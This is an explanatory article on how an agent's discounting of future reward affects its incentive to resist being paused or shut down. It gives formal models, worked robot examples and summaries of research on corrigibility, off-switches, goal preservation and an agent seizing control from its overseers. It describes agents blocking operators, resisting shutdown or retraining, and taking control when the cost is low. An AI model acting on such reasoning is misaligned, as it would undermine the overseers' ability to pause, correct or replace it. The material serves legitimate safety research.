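# How an agent's way of discounting the future affects its incentive to resist being paused

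## Pausing, shutting down and discounting: the basic ideas

An artificial agent working towards a goal over many steps can lose something when its operator interrupts it, which can give it a reason to prevent the interruption. The strength of that reason depends partly on how the agent discounts the future, meaning how much less it values a reward that arrives later. The question is part of both decision theory and AI safety research, where it bears on whether people can stop a machine they have already started.

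A robot loads parcels into a lorry and receives a reward of 100 when the lorry is full. With twenty steps of work left, its operator decides to pause it for ten steps to check a sensor, after which it will carry on where it left off. The robot could keep the operator out by closing the gate of the loading bay, but it would immediately lose some reward by doing so. A robot that values a full lorry equally at any date might give up nothing to avoid the pause, while one that values an early lorry more might give up a good deal. If the operator meant to scrap the robot instead, a robot that didn't resist would never fill the lorry, so the amount it would give up could be quite different.

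Words such as "value" and "want" are shorthand when applied to a machine. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) applies them to any agent that acts as if it has beliefs and desires, just as a chess program acts as if it wants checkmate.

### States, actions, rewards and values

The standard mathematical setting for such questions is the Markov decision process. Time moves in steps. At each step the world is in some *state* (so many parcels loaded, the gate open or shut) and the agent chooses an *action*. State and action together fix the probabilities of the next state, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The name "Markov" marks the assumption that the present state contains everything in the past that bears on what happens next. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the *value* of a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from following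 it, with a weight on each reward according to its delay:

V(s, π) = E[ d(0)·r₀ + d(1)·r₁ + d(2)·r₂ + … ]

Here s is the starting state, π the policy, rₜ the reward t steps from now, and E the average over possible outcomes. The *discount function* d has d(0) = 1, so an immediate reward counts in full. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

In this picture the agent maximises reward. In machine learning, reward is also the signal that engineers use to train an agent, and a trained agent does not necessarily value reward. Thornley considers an agent that has already finished training, so the agent has preferences over whole sequences of states and actions instead of a reward function. Most of the arithmetic about discounting is easier with rewards, though.

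### Three ways to weigh a delay

An exponential discounter multiplies a reward's weight by the same number, the *discount factor* γ, for each further step of delay:

d(t) = γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1

A hyperbolic discounter has weights that fall quickly at first and then more and more slowly, at a rate set by a positive number k:

d(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

An agent that does not discount gives every reward full weight, however late it comes:

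d(t) = 1

With γ at 0.9 and k at 1/9, the first two agents treat the first step of delay identically and then part ways.

| Delay in steps | Exponential (γ = 0.9) | Hyperbolic (k = 1/9) | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.08 | 1 |

Each extra step of delay reduces an outcome's remaining value by a tenth for the exponential agent. The hyperbolic agent also takes off a tenth for the first step, but less than a hundredth for the step from 100 to 101. This unevenness can make it reverse its preference between two outcomes at fixed times as those times approach.

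*Patience* is how little a reward's value falls with delay. An exponential discounter is more patient the closer its γ is to 1, but its patience in real time also depends on the length of a step. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) gives an agent with γ = 0.99 as an example of a far-sighted one. Such an agent still discounts a reward a hundred steps away to about 37% of its full weight. A hundred steps is under two minutes if a step is a second, and more than three months if a step is a day.

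Exponential discounting is popular partly because a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to a finite total, 1/(1 − γ). The same series has no finite total for an agent that does not discount, or for a hyperbolic one, whose weights shrink too slowly. Anyone who models those agents has to limit the number of steps or compare policies another way, such as by average reward per step.

### Pause and shutdown, prize and stream, and two clocks

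A *pause* is an interruption, of known or unknown length, after which the agent resumes with the same goals. A *shutdown* is an interruption after which the agent never resumes. If someone rewrites the agent's goals while it is off, the interruption is not a pause in this sense, even if the machine starts up again.

In *SurvAIval*, a benchmark in which AI agents make decisions about their own operation, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a request to accept shutdown can mean a short pause or permanent deletion. They treat the two as differing in how much is at stake for the agent. However, the milder condition they compared with deletion was a restricted mode, not a pause.

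Even the person who stops a system may not know whether the stop will be a pause or a permanent shutdown. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending with a global release on July 1. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, uses the episode to show how little guidance the law gives on restarting. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar. But of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding duties about stopping, and none fully specifies when a stopped system may resume. An agent under such rules would have to guess how long a stop will last and whether it will end at all.

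The effect of an interruption also depends on how the reward arrives. The reward for filling the lorry is a *prize*, a single reward for finishing a task. If the robot instead earned 1 for every step in operation, its reward would be a *stream*. A pause postpones a prize, whereas in a stream it leaves some steps without reward. The robot can make up that loss afterwards if its working life ends after a fixed number of steps in operation, rather than on a fixed date.

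Finally, the length of a delay depends on the clock used to measure it. The *agent clock* counts only the agent's own steps, so a full lorry that was twenty steps away before a pause is still twenty steps away when the robot restarts. The *calendar clock* counts outside time, so a ten-step sensor check moves the full lorry from twenty steps away to thirty. In a Markov decision process, the modeller chooses between these clocks by representing the pause either as ten steps in a "paused" state or as no steps at all, with the last step before the pause followed directly by the first step after it. Two robots with the same γ may therefore give different weights to the same lorry if they use different clocks.

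The world can also change during a pause, whichever clock the agent uses. If the lorry leaves at a fixed hour, a robot paused for ten steps may miss the prize entirely. This loss does not come from impatience, so an agent that does not discount would suffer it too.

### Why an agent might avoid its off-switch

In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing spoke of keeping intelligent machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes this passage at the start. The best-known early argument that a machine might have reason to prevent this is in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007; published 2008), which argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully. In a talk in March 2008, later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. Once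 someone turns it off or destroys it, the robot "plays no more games of chess", so any action that lets this happen scores very low by the robot's own standard. The goal of playing chess is therefore enough to give the robot a reason to resist, even if nobody builds in a survival instinct.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the argument in steps. First, for a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it preserves itself. Second, agents with such goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation, which includes avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that the second step does not follow from the first. An agent may have several goals, including respect for people's preferences, and what serves one goal may not serve them all taken together. The conclusion needs further assumptions about what the goals are and how much weight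 each has. The objection weakens sweeping claims about all advanced AI, but it does not apply to the lorry robot, which has only one goal by stipulation.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a different exception. In their game, a robot can do better by leaving its off switch enabled if it is unsure what a person wants and treats the person's decision to switch it off as evidence of what they want.

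The argument led to an engineering puzzle called the *shutdown problem*, which goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). *Corrigibility* calls an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. As a small test case, the paper considers an agent with a button that causes it to "stop operating". It looks for a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) under which the agent shuts down when the button is pressed, does nothing to prevent or cause the press, makes sure that any agents it builds also obey the button, and otherwise does its job. In the paper's model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The paper proves that the agent will take an action that would otherwise score worse to make a press less likely if the score for an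 obedient shutdown is too low, or to get the button pressed if that score is too high. None of the utility functions it examines meets all the requirements.

These arguments concern shutdown, and they depend largely on shutdown being permanent. Once switched off, the chess robot plays no more games. The model of Soares and colleagues ends with the agent's second action, so there is no later step at which the agent could resume. In Thornley's version, pressing the button leads to a terminal state. In a proof in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), switching off yields zero reward at every later step and so has a value of exactly zero. An optimal agent therefore resists whenever carrying on has positive value.

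The same holds for a general theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about how optimal agents tend to keep their options open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that the theorem relies on states that can lead only to themselves. Agents tend to avoid such a state because it rules out every other option, and in the paper's example this holds at any discount rate. Shutdown is such a state, but a pause is not, because the agent can leave it.

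Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also repeat Stuart Russell's line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot switched off for an hour can still fetch the coffee later, so the standard argument does not settle what an agent would do about a pause. That depends on how much worse a late result is for the agent.

At least one formal analysis covers both pausing and permanent shutdown. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes a robot whose objective is to maintain people's ability to reach a wide range of goals. The robot can enable or disable a pause button and a separate destroy button. For most settings of the model, it disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless either kind of interruption is too likely or the person depends too heavily on the robot's help. The relevant loss is the person's rather than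 the robot's, but it is likewise temporary after a pause and permanent after destruction.

### The price of avoiding a pause

To compare agents one needs a common measure of how much a pause matters to them. The *price of avoiding a pause* is the most immediate reward that an agent would give up to prevent a given pause. It equals the value of running on without interruption, less the value of accepting the pause:

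price = V(no pause) − V(pause)

If the robot's price is 12, it will give up 11 to close the gate but will leave it open rather than give up 13. A price of zero means the robot is indifferent to being paused, and a negative price means it would give something up to be paused.

Work on shutdown often uses differences of this kind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure a robot's incentive to leave its off-switch usable as the difference in value between doing so and the next best option. Saklakov calculates how low the one-time cost of seizing control from human overseers must be for a self-interested agent to gain by doing it. This threshold is in effect the most the agent would give up to avoid shutdown.

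The amount of reward an agent would give up to avoid a pause is measured in arbitrary units. Doubling every reward doubles that amount without changing the agent's behaviour, so a comparison between a patient and an impatient agent is fair only if both face the same lorry and the same 100. The definition also assumes that giving up the reward is certain to prevent the pause. Thornley's agents can only lower the probability that someone presses the button, and an agent that maximises expected reward would give up less to reduce the chance of a pause than to rule it out.

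The price measures only an agent's incentive to resist, not whether it can or will resist. Thornley's example of an agent without the ability is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which has no knowledge that people could turn it off and no means of stopping them. Saklakov instead assumes, to keep the analysis simple, that an agent that tries to take control always succeeds. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to rely on inability for safety by building a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a clever enough system may find a way round its restraints.

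In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) also distinguish an agent's decision to obey from whether it in fact shuts down. An agent may decide to obey but fail because it has already set up other agents that keep running, and a person who pulls the plug can shut down an agent that had decided to disobey. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might talk the user out of ending the conversation, or open a new chat window after being told to stop.

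Carey and Everitt define good conduct by what the agent does, partly because an observer can test that without knowing how the agent works inside. Zhang and colleagues likewise define self-preservation by behaviour, and record the agent's stated reason separately. Because behaviour can be described without knowing what is inside the agent, an observer can't infer an agent's price from its behaviour alone. A robot with a price of 40 will stop on command if it has no way to reach the gate, and a robot with a price of zero may still keep the operator out because it happens to have parked in the doorway.

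## An exponential discounter facing a pause that will end

How much reward an exponential discounter would give up to avoid a pause depends on its discount factor, the length of the pause and the rewards still to come. In the simplest case, the pause starts at once and is certain to last exactly k steps. The robot earns nothing during the pause and finds the loading bay unchanged afterwards. We assume for now that it discounts by the calendar clock.

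### The cost of a pause of known length

Suppose a prize R is n steps away. If the robot works on without interruption, the prize is worth γⁿR to it now. A pause of k steps moves the prize to n + k steps away, where it is worth γⁿ⁺ᵏR. The pause therefore costs the difference:

cost to a prize = γⁿR − γⁿ⁺ᵏR = γⁿ(1 − γᵏ)R

A stream that pays r at every step, starting now and never ending, is worth r/(1 − γ), which is also Saklakov's figure for an agent that people never shut down. A pause that starts at once removes the first k rewards:

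cost to a stream = r + γr + … + γᵏ⁻¹r = r(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

If the robot were shut down at the same moment, it would lose all its future reward, worth γⁿR for the prize and r/(1 − γ) for the stream. Dividing the loss from the pause by the loss from the shutdown gives 1 − γᵏ in both cases. The fractions match because a pause delays the robot's whole future by k steps, and each step of delay multiplies the value of that future by γ. If V is the value of running without interruption, the robot loses V from a shutdown and (1 − γᵏ)V from a pause.

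The figures below are for a ten-step pause and a prize of 100 for a lorry that needs twenty more steps of work.

| γ | Cost of the pause as a fraction of the cost of a shutdown | Stream: cost of the pause | Stream: cost of a shutdown | Prize of 100: cost of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 2.0r | 2r | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.651 | 6.5r | 10r | 7.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.096 | 9.6r | 100r | 7.8 |
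| 0.999 | 0.010 | 10.0r | 1,000r | 1.0 |

As the agent becomes more patient, the pause removes a smaller fraction of a reward stream's value but a larger absolute amount. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives a worked example with γ = 0.5, where a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth only 2. Losing the next ten steps of that stream is almost as bad as losing all of it. A patient agent gives each of the ten missing rewards nearly its full weight, so its loss approaches kr, the loss of an agent that does not discount at all. But the rewards after the pause also count for more, and their total grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

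Patience can therefore make a robot more likely to resist a pause, even though it makes the loss from a pause small compared with the loss from a shutdown. Suppose a stream-earning robot must give up 8r to close the gate. With γ = 0.9, it will leave the gate open, since it would lose only 6.5r from the pause. With γ = 0.99, it would lose more than 8r, so it will close the gate.

How long a pause must be to be comparable to a shutdown also depends on γ. A pause of k steps loses the agent half as much value as a shutdown when γᵏ = ½. This pause is one step long at γ = 0.5, about 7 steps at 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999.

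A numerical version of the robot with a pause button and a destroy button fits this pattern. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) sets γ at 0.99 and has the robot assume a 1% chance that the person uses either button whenever it is available. In most cases the robot enables only the pause button. The 9.6% in the table does not apply exactly, because the robot's objective is the person's power rather than its own reward, and its pauses have no fixed length.

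### Why a moderately patient agent may pay most

For the single prize, the agent would give up almost the same amount to avoid the pause at γ = 0.9 as at γ = 0.99. The amount peaks somewhere between these values and falls as γ approaches 0 or 1. An impatient agent has little to lose because it cares little about a prize twenty steps away, while a very patient agent values the prize highly but hardly minds getting it ten steps late.

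To find the peak, write x for γᵏ. The cost as a share of R is then xⁿ/ᵏ(1 − x), where the exponent is n divided by k. Setting its derivative to zero gives (n/k)(1 − x) = x, and so

γᵏ = n/(n + k)

With n = 20 and k = 10, the loss from the pause is largest when γ¹⁰ is 2/3, which makes γ about 0.96. The loss is then (2/3)² × (1/3) = 4/27 of R, or 0.148R, which is 14.8 for the lorry. If closing the gate means a loss of 10, robots with γ between roughly 0.915 and 0.986 will close it, and those outside that range will let the operator in.

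The γ at which a robot would give up the most to avoid the pause rises with the number of steps left. When the lorry needs one more step, the peak is at a γ of about 0.79, where the robot would give up 72. When the lorry needs two hundred, the peak is at about 0.995, where the robot would give up only 1.8. The amount any one robot would give up also changes as it works. At γ = 0.9 it rises by a ninth with every step completed, from 7.9 with twenty steps left to 22.7 with ten left and 58.6 with one left. An operator who has to interrupt an impatient robot will therefore meet less resistance early in the job. At γ = 0.999 the timing makes almost no difference.

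These results hold only when there is a single prize. Suppose instead that a new lorry arrives as soon as the robot fills the old one, and that each takes twenty steps to fill and earns a reward of 100. A pause then delays every later lorry too. A ten-step pause reduces the discounted value of the robot's rewards by 9.0 at γ = 0.9, 42.9 at 0.99 and 49.3 at 0.999. The loss no longer peaks and then falls as γ rises, and the prizes act like a stream of rewards averaging 5 per step. So a designer can't tell whether more patience will raise or lower the amount a robot would give up to avoid a pause without knowing whether more work will follow the present job.

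### Which clock the agent discounts by

On the agent clock, the same pause doesn't reduce the discounted value of the reward at any γ, because the number of steps before the lorry is full stays the same. A stream of rewards also keeps its value, because it resumes with its next term. This holds only if the world doesn't change during the pause.

A robot loses the same amount from a shutdown on both clocks, because its next step never comes. A robot that discounts by its own steps may therefore be willing to give up nothing to avoid a pause but a great deal to avoid a shutdown.

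In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from experience to maximise reward, γ applies once per *timestep* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, 2025). The formula doesn't specify how much outside time passes between timesteps. Modellers usually assume that the environment changes only when the agent acts, which *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) calls the "Implicit Pause-able Environment Assumption".

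*Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) objects that this assumption suits board games, where the board doesn't change while a player thinks, but not machines in a world that keeps changing. Engineers can preserve the assumption by freezing the simulation while the agent chooses. If an operator freezes the whole simulation for an hour, the hour contains no timesteps, so an ordinary reinforcement learner is on the agent clock. If the operator lets the simulation run and forces the agent to do nothing, every idle step is a timestep, so the agent is on the calendar clock, even though its program and γ are the same.

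Semi-Markov models, which extend the Markov decision process to decisions of varying length, discount by the calendar clock. A single decision, such as "go to the door", may last a random number of steps τ. The model discounts rewards along the way by the steps elapsed, and multiplies the value of whatever follows by γ to the power τ. If a modeller represents a ten-step pause as one long decision, the model therefore discounts the value of whatever follows by the full ten steps.

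The same method works for a pause of unknown length that is sure to end. The agent's expected loss is V times the average of 1 − γ^τ over the possible lengths. Suppose a pause is equally likely to last one step or nineteen, for an average of ten. At γ = 0.9, the expected loss is 48% of what the agent would lose in a shutdown, compared with 65% for a pause of exactly ten steps. An exponential discounter prefers the uncertain pause because the steps saved if the pause is short are worth more to it than the steps added if the pause is long.

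In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) define a model in which calendar time advances in ticks whether or not the agent acts, and the discount applies to every tick. In one experiment, they trained two simple reinforcement learners on tasks with deadlines. Before acting, each agent chose one of five levels of deliberation, and the more accurate levels took longer. One agent was trained with the clock running while it deliberated, and the other was trained as if deliberation took no time.

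Li and colleagues then tested both agents on tasks where time passed while they deliberated. The agent that had learned to act as if delay had no consequences chose the slowest level in 94% of episodes and missed the deadline in 79%. The other agent chose it in 21% of episodes and never missed the deadline. It succeeded in 47% of its tasks, compared with 16% for the first agent. The delays came from the agents' own deliberation, so the experiment did not test how they would react to an operator pausing them. Still, an agent that has learned that delay has no consequences would presumably be indifferent to a pause too, even one that made it miss a deadline. Its lack of resistance would come from a mistake about the world, which further training on tasks like these could correct.

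### Deadlines, rivals and decay

Outside a simulation, the world usually carries on while an agent is paused. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) models this by adding a *default behaviour* to the decision process, which takes over whenever the agent has no action ready. A robot might stand still, for example, or repeat its last movement. The paper compares the agent's reward with that of an ideal agent that acts at every step. In the worst case, the part of the shortfall caused by inaction grows in proportion to the number of steps missed. The paper studies large models that take too long to choose an action, but a paused agent misses steps in the same way.

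An agent may also lose less from a pause if its work continues without it. If a person keeps loading the lorry at the robot's usual speed during the ten-step sensor check, and the robot receives its reward no matter who does the loading, the robot loses nothing on either clock.

A deadline has the opposite effect. Suppose the lorry leaves in twenty-five steps, full or not. A pause of five steps delays the prize, but with a pause of ten steps the robot misses the lorry and loses γⁿR, as much as it would lose from a shutdown. A pause can also reduce the prize gradually. If the cargo is fruit that spoils while the robot stands idle, each step of the pause might take 2% off the prize. A rival robot with a 2% chance per step of permanently taking over the job would have the same effect on average.

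| γ | World stands still | Prize shrinks by 2% per step of the pause | Lorry leaves before the robot can finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 8.7 | 12.2 |
| 0.99 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 81.8 |
| 0.999 | 1.0 | 18.7 | 98.0 |

These figures show the value each robot loses from the ten-step pause when the prize is 100, still on the calendar clock. The deadline raises the loss by about half for the least patient of the three robots and a hundredfold for the most patient. A robot with γ = 0.999 would give up very little to avoid a delay, but almost the whole prize to avoid missing the lorry. An operator who relies on patience to keep a robot cooperative therefore has to know what else is waiting on the robot's work.

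On the agent clock, only the spoiled fruit and the missed lorry would still count against the pause.

Impatience and decay both increase what an agent would give up to avoid a pause, so that amount alone does not show how patient the agent is. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) makes this point about discounting in general, noting that a reward that grows more slowly produces the same choices as steeper discounting. Someone who discounts food and money at the same rate will seem more impatient about food, because food perishes. A robot that resists a pause may have a low γ, or it may have a high γ and a lorry full of strawberries that would spoil while it waited.

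### A pause that improves the task

Operators often pause a machine to improve something. Tannira and Bettencourt derive a rule for such cases by comparing decisions in economics, biology, psychology and machine learning. The value of a reward is its size when collected multiplied by the discount factor for the delay. Waiting increases the size but lowers the discount factor. The agent should therefore wait as long as the reward's proportional growth rate exceeds the discount rate, and collect when the two rates are equal.

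An exponential discounter's discount rate is −ln γ, so the reward has to grow by a factor of at least 1/γ per step to make waiting worthwhile. That is about 1% per step at γ = 0.99 and 11% at γ = 0.9. Over a ten-step pause, the reward has to grow by about 11% at γ = 0.99 and nearly triple at γ = 0.9.

Suppose the sensor check would raise the prize for a full lorry from 100 to 115, because the robot would drop fewer parcels. With γ = 0.99, the robot values the lorry at 81.8 without the pause and 85.1 with it, so it would give up as much as 3.3 in reward to have the check. A robot with γ = 0.9 values the lorry at 12.2 without the pause and 4.9 with it, so it would give up as much as 7.3 to keep the engineer out. Both robots may know exactly what the check would achieve, in which case explaining its benefits to the impatient one would not make it accept the pause.

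The growth rate may also change during the pause. Tannira and Bettencourt show that there is a best time to collect a reward that grows by a fixed amount per unit of time, because that amount becomes a shrinking proportion of the total. If an inspection adds 2 to the prize of 100 at every step, a robot with γ = 0.99 will welcome about fifty steps of it. After that, another step adds less than 1%, and the robot would prefer to resume work. A robot with γ = 0.9 would object to even the first step, which adds only 2%.

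The rule is about an agent that chooses when to collect, whereas an operator imposes a pause. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) brings out the difference in a financial model of a company that has to postpone a product launch. If the company has committed itself to launching, a forced delay of length Δ costs it

V(1 − e^(−δΔ)) − I(1 − e^(−rΔ))

Here V is the value of the product, I the cost of launching it, δ the rate at which waiting erodes the product's discounted value, and r the interest rate. The second term is what the company gains by paying the launch cost later. With a product worth 100, a cost of 90, δ at 2% a year and r at 5%, a year's delay loses about 2.0 and saves about 4.4, for a net gain of about 2.4. But the paper proves that a forced delay can never benefit a company that was free to choose its launch date, because it would already have chosen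 to wait if waiting were worthwhile.

The same reasoning limits when a robot will give up reward to be paused. If it can get the same benefit by standing idle, it has no reason to give up anything for a pause. It gains from the operator's pause only if the pause brings something that idling would not, such as an engineer who will open the casing only when the motors are off.

### Pauses that postpone losses

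An exponential discounter can gain from a pause when some of its future rewards are negative. Suppose the robot faces a fine of 100 in twenty steps and expects no other rewards or penalties. With γ = 0.9, it would give up as much as 7.9 to be paused for ten steps if the pause also delays the fine. It would give up as much as 12.2 to be shut down, since that removes the fine altogether. In general, a pause reduces the value of the agent's future by (1 − γᵏ)V, so an exponential discounter welcomes a pause whenever V, the total discounted value of its future, is negative, and welcomes a shutdown even more.

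Tannira and Bettencourt's rule reverses for losses. An agent should postpone a loss as long as the loss grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it. If that remains true at every date, the agent postpones the loss forever. They call this a "seemingly 'rational' but ruinous course" and compare it to runaway debt. A robot facing such a loss would want one pause after another.

Many people instead choose to get an unpleasant event over with. Tannira and Bettencourt explain this by dread, which they model as an extra penalty for every moment spent waiting. When the dread penalty per unit of time, as a share of the loss, exceeds the discount rate, the agent prefers to take the loss at once. An engineer could use the same arithmetic to stop a machine from stalling. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of more than 1% of the outstanding loss per step would be enough, as long as it continued during pauses.

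Murphy (2013) built the best-known machine that paused to avoid losing, a program that plays Nintendo games, and described it in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*. The program uses a short recording of a person playing to find places in the console's memory where the numbers tend to go up, such as the score, and it treats further increases as progress. To choose its moves, it tries out dozens of possible sequences of button presses, each lasting up to about 13 seconds of game time, and commits to the most promising next ten frames, about a sixth of a second.

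This worked quite well for Super Mario Bros. but very badly for Tetris, where the player packs falling blocks into complete rows. Placing a block earns a few points, so the program piled blocks up quickly and never completed a row. Just before the next block would have ended the game, the program paused it and left it paused.

Orseau and Armstrong cite the Tetris episode as an example of how hard it is to design a reward function. It is weaker evidence about impatience, because Murphy describes no discount factor in the program and a permanent pause also appeals to patient agents. If a loss of 100 is due in twenty steps, an agent with γ = 0.999 gains only 1.0 from delaying it ten steps but 98.0 from avoiding it forever. The Tetris program could keep the game paused indefinitely, so it could avoid losing forever.

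The program's pause also differed from an operator's because it froze the game while the program kept searching. This helped in Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles. When every sequence it had tried looked bad, the program paused for about a thousand frames until it found a good one, then resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession. Murphy suspects that the pause itself looked like modest progress because a few numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, kept increasing. If someone had stopped the program and left Tetris running, the next block would have fallen and ended the game.

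## An exponential discounter facing a pause that may become permanent

An operator who pauses a robot for ten steps may never restart it. The sensor check might reveal a fault that costs too much to repair, or the firm might lose its haulage contract in the meantime. Let ε be the robot's own estimate of the probability that it never resumes. If it does resume, it loses the fraction 1 − γᵏ of its future's value, as it would from any pause of k steps. If it doesn't, it loses all of that value. On average, the pause therefore costs this fraction of what a shutdown would cost:

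ε + (1 − ε)(1 − γᵏ)

For a ten-step pause and a 5% chance of never resuming, the formula gives these results:

| γ | Pause that is sure to end | Pause with a 5% chance of never ending | Share of that cost due to the ε term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.651 | 0.669 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.141 | 36% |
| 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.059 | 84% |

The chance that the pause becomes permanent hardly affects the impatient robot (γ = 0.9), which already loses about two-thirds of its future's value from the delay alone. With twenty steps left before a prize of 100, it would give up 8.1 to avoid the pause instead of 7.9. The most patient robot would give up 5.8 instead of 1.0, about six times as much.

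An operator who wants to reduce resistance should therefore treat the two robots differently. Suppose the operator can either halve the pause to five steps or convince the robot that its chance of never resuming is 1% rather than 5%. At γ = 0.9, halving the pause reduces the fraction from 0.67 to 0.44, while the reassurance reduces it only to 0.65. At γ = 0.999, halving the pause reduces it only from 0.059 to 0.055, while the reassurance reduces it to 0.020.

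On the agent clock, the delay doesn't reduce the future's value, so the fraction is ε at every γ. A robot using this clock would give up as much as 5% of its future's value to avoid this pause, though it would give up nothing to avoid one it knows will end.

Doubt about whether it will ever resume can also make a robot resist a pause it would otherwise welcome. Suppose a ten-step sensor check would raise a robot's prize from 100 to 115. With γ = 0.99, the robot would give up some reward to have the check if it were sure to resume afterward. If it put the chance of never resuming above about 3.8%, it would instead give up reward to prevent the check.

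### When nobody has set a restart date

Perez found that rules about stopping AI systems seldom settle when a stopped system may resume, so a robot may have no date to expect. Suppose instead that at each step of the pause the operator restarts it with probability q. The average pause then lasts 1/q steps, and its cost as a fraction of a shutdown's is

(1 − γ) / (1 − (1 − q)γ)

If q is 1%, the pause lasts a hundred steps on average. A robot with γ = 0.9 loses about 92% as much from it as from a shutdown, compared with 50% at γ = 0.99 and 9% at γ = 0.999. The least patient robot therefore has almost as much reason to resist the pause as to resist being shut down, even though the pause is certain to end eventually. The fraction is about one half whenever q equals 1 − γ.

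The operator might also scrap the robot during the pause, with probability s at each step. The robot's loss from the pause, as a fraction of its loss from a shutdown, then becomes (1 − (1 − s)γ) / (1 − (1 − q − s)γ). With q at 10% and s at 0.5%, the robot has a 4.8% chance of never resuming. This raises the fraction from 1.0% to 5.7% at γ = 0.999, and from 53% to 54% at γ = 0.9.

### A pause that changes the agent's goals

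An operator may use the pause to give the robot a new goal, such as sweeping the yard. The robot then starts up again, but the lorry doesn't get filled. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes changing an agent's goal as equivalent to shutting the agent down and replacing it with a different one. The robot's estimate of ε should therefore include the chance that its goal is changed as well as the chance that it is scrapped.

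The old goal matters because the robot still has it when it decides whether to close the gate. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the example of a machine built to make paperclips. When the machine considers changing its goal, it compares the options by how many paperclips each would produce, so it will probably keep its present goal.

Rewriting the agent's goal is exactly as bad for the old goal as a shutdown only if the new agent does nothing for the old goal. A robot that now sweeps the yard but still loads half as many lorries as before preserves half of the old goal's value, apart from the delay. A robot that now unloads lorries could be worse for the old goal than a scrapped one. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a simulated agent had an incentive to avoid creating successors with a different reward function,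 but only if the difference would lead them to choose actions that scored worse by the original function.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it by the time it fails to achieve it. A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper responds with the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the desire to paint it unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argues that keeping the goal is a necessary means to painting the wall, so if Marian decides not to press the button, she fails to take a necessary means to a goal she still has.

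Whether an exponential discounter has an incentive to resist depends on how the designer defines its value. The robot in these examples uses its present reward function to score every future step, including those after a rewrite, so a rewrite looks like a loss. A designer could instead have it score each step by the goal it will have at that step. One participant in the LessWrong discussion points out that such an agent would want to give itself very easy goals immediately.

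Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of doing so and judges the future by its current utility function. This makes it hard for an operator to change the agent's goals, because the rule that stops the agent from rewriting them also gives it a reason to stop the operator from doing so.

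A fully impatient agent (γ = 0) is an exception. Hudson notes that it has no instrumental reason to protect its goal, because it gives no weight to what happens after the present step. It would still object to a pause that began immediately, because it would lose the present step's reward. Hudson also notes that an agent might accept an update that changed both its goal and its abilities. The lorry robot might also prefer being rewritten to being scrapped if the rewritten robot would still load a few lorries.

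### Paying to end the risk of shutdown

So far the robot has faced a single interruption. Saklakov models an agent that is at risk for as long as people control it. The agent earns r at every step, and at every step there is a probability p that people shut it down permanently. It can take control from them at a one-time cost C, after which nobody can ever shut it down. The action also takes up a step in which it would otherwise have earned r. Its two options are worth

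V(comply) = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

V(take control) = −C + γr / (1 − γ)

Let r be 1 and p be 1%. At γ = 0.99, complying is worth 50.3 and taking control is worth 99 − C, so the agent gains by resisting if C is below about 48.7. At γ = 0.9, complying is worth 9.2 and taking control is worth 9.0 − C, so the agent loses by resisting even if C is zero. Safety from shutdown is worth only 0.83 to this agent, less than the reward of 1 that it would miss while taking control.

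When C is zero, Saklakov's condition for resisting simplifies to γ > 1/(1 + √p), or about 0.91 when p is 1%. Above that level, the largest C at which resisting is worthwhile rises quickly and reaches 908 at γ = 0.999. Thornley proves a more general theorem linking patience to resistance.

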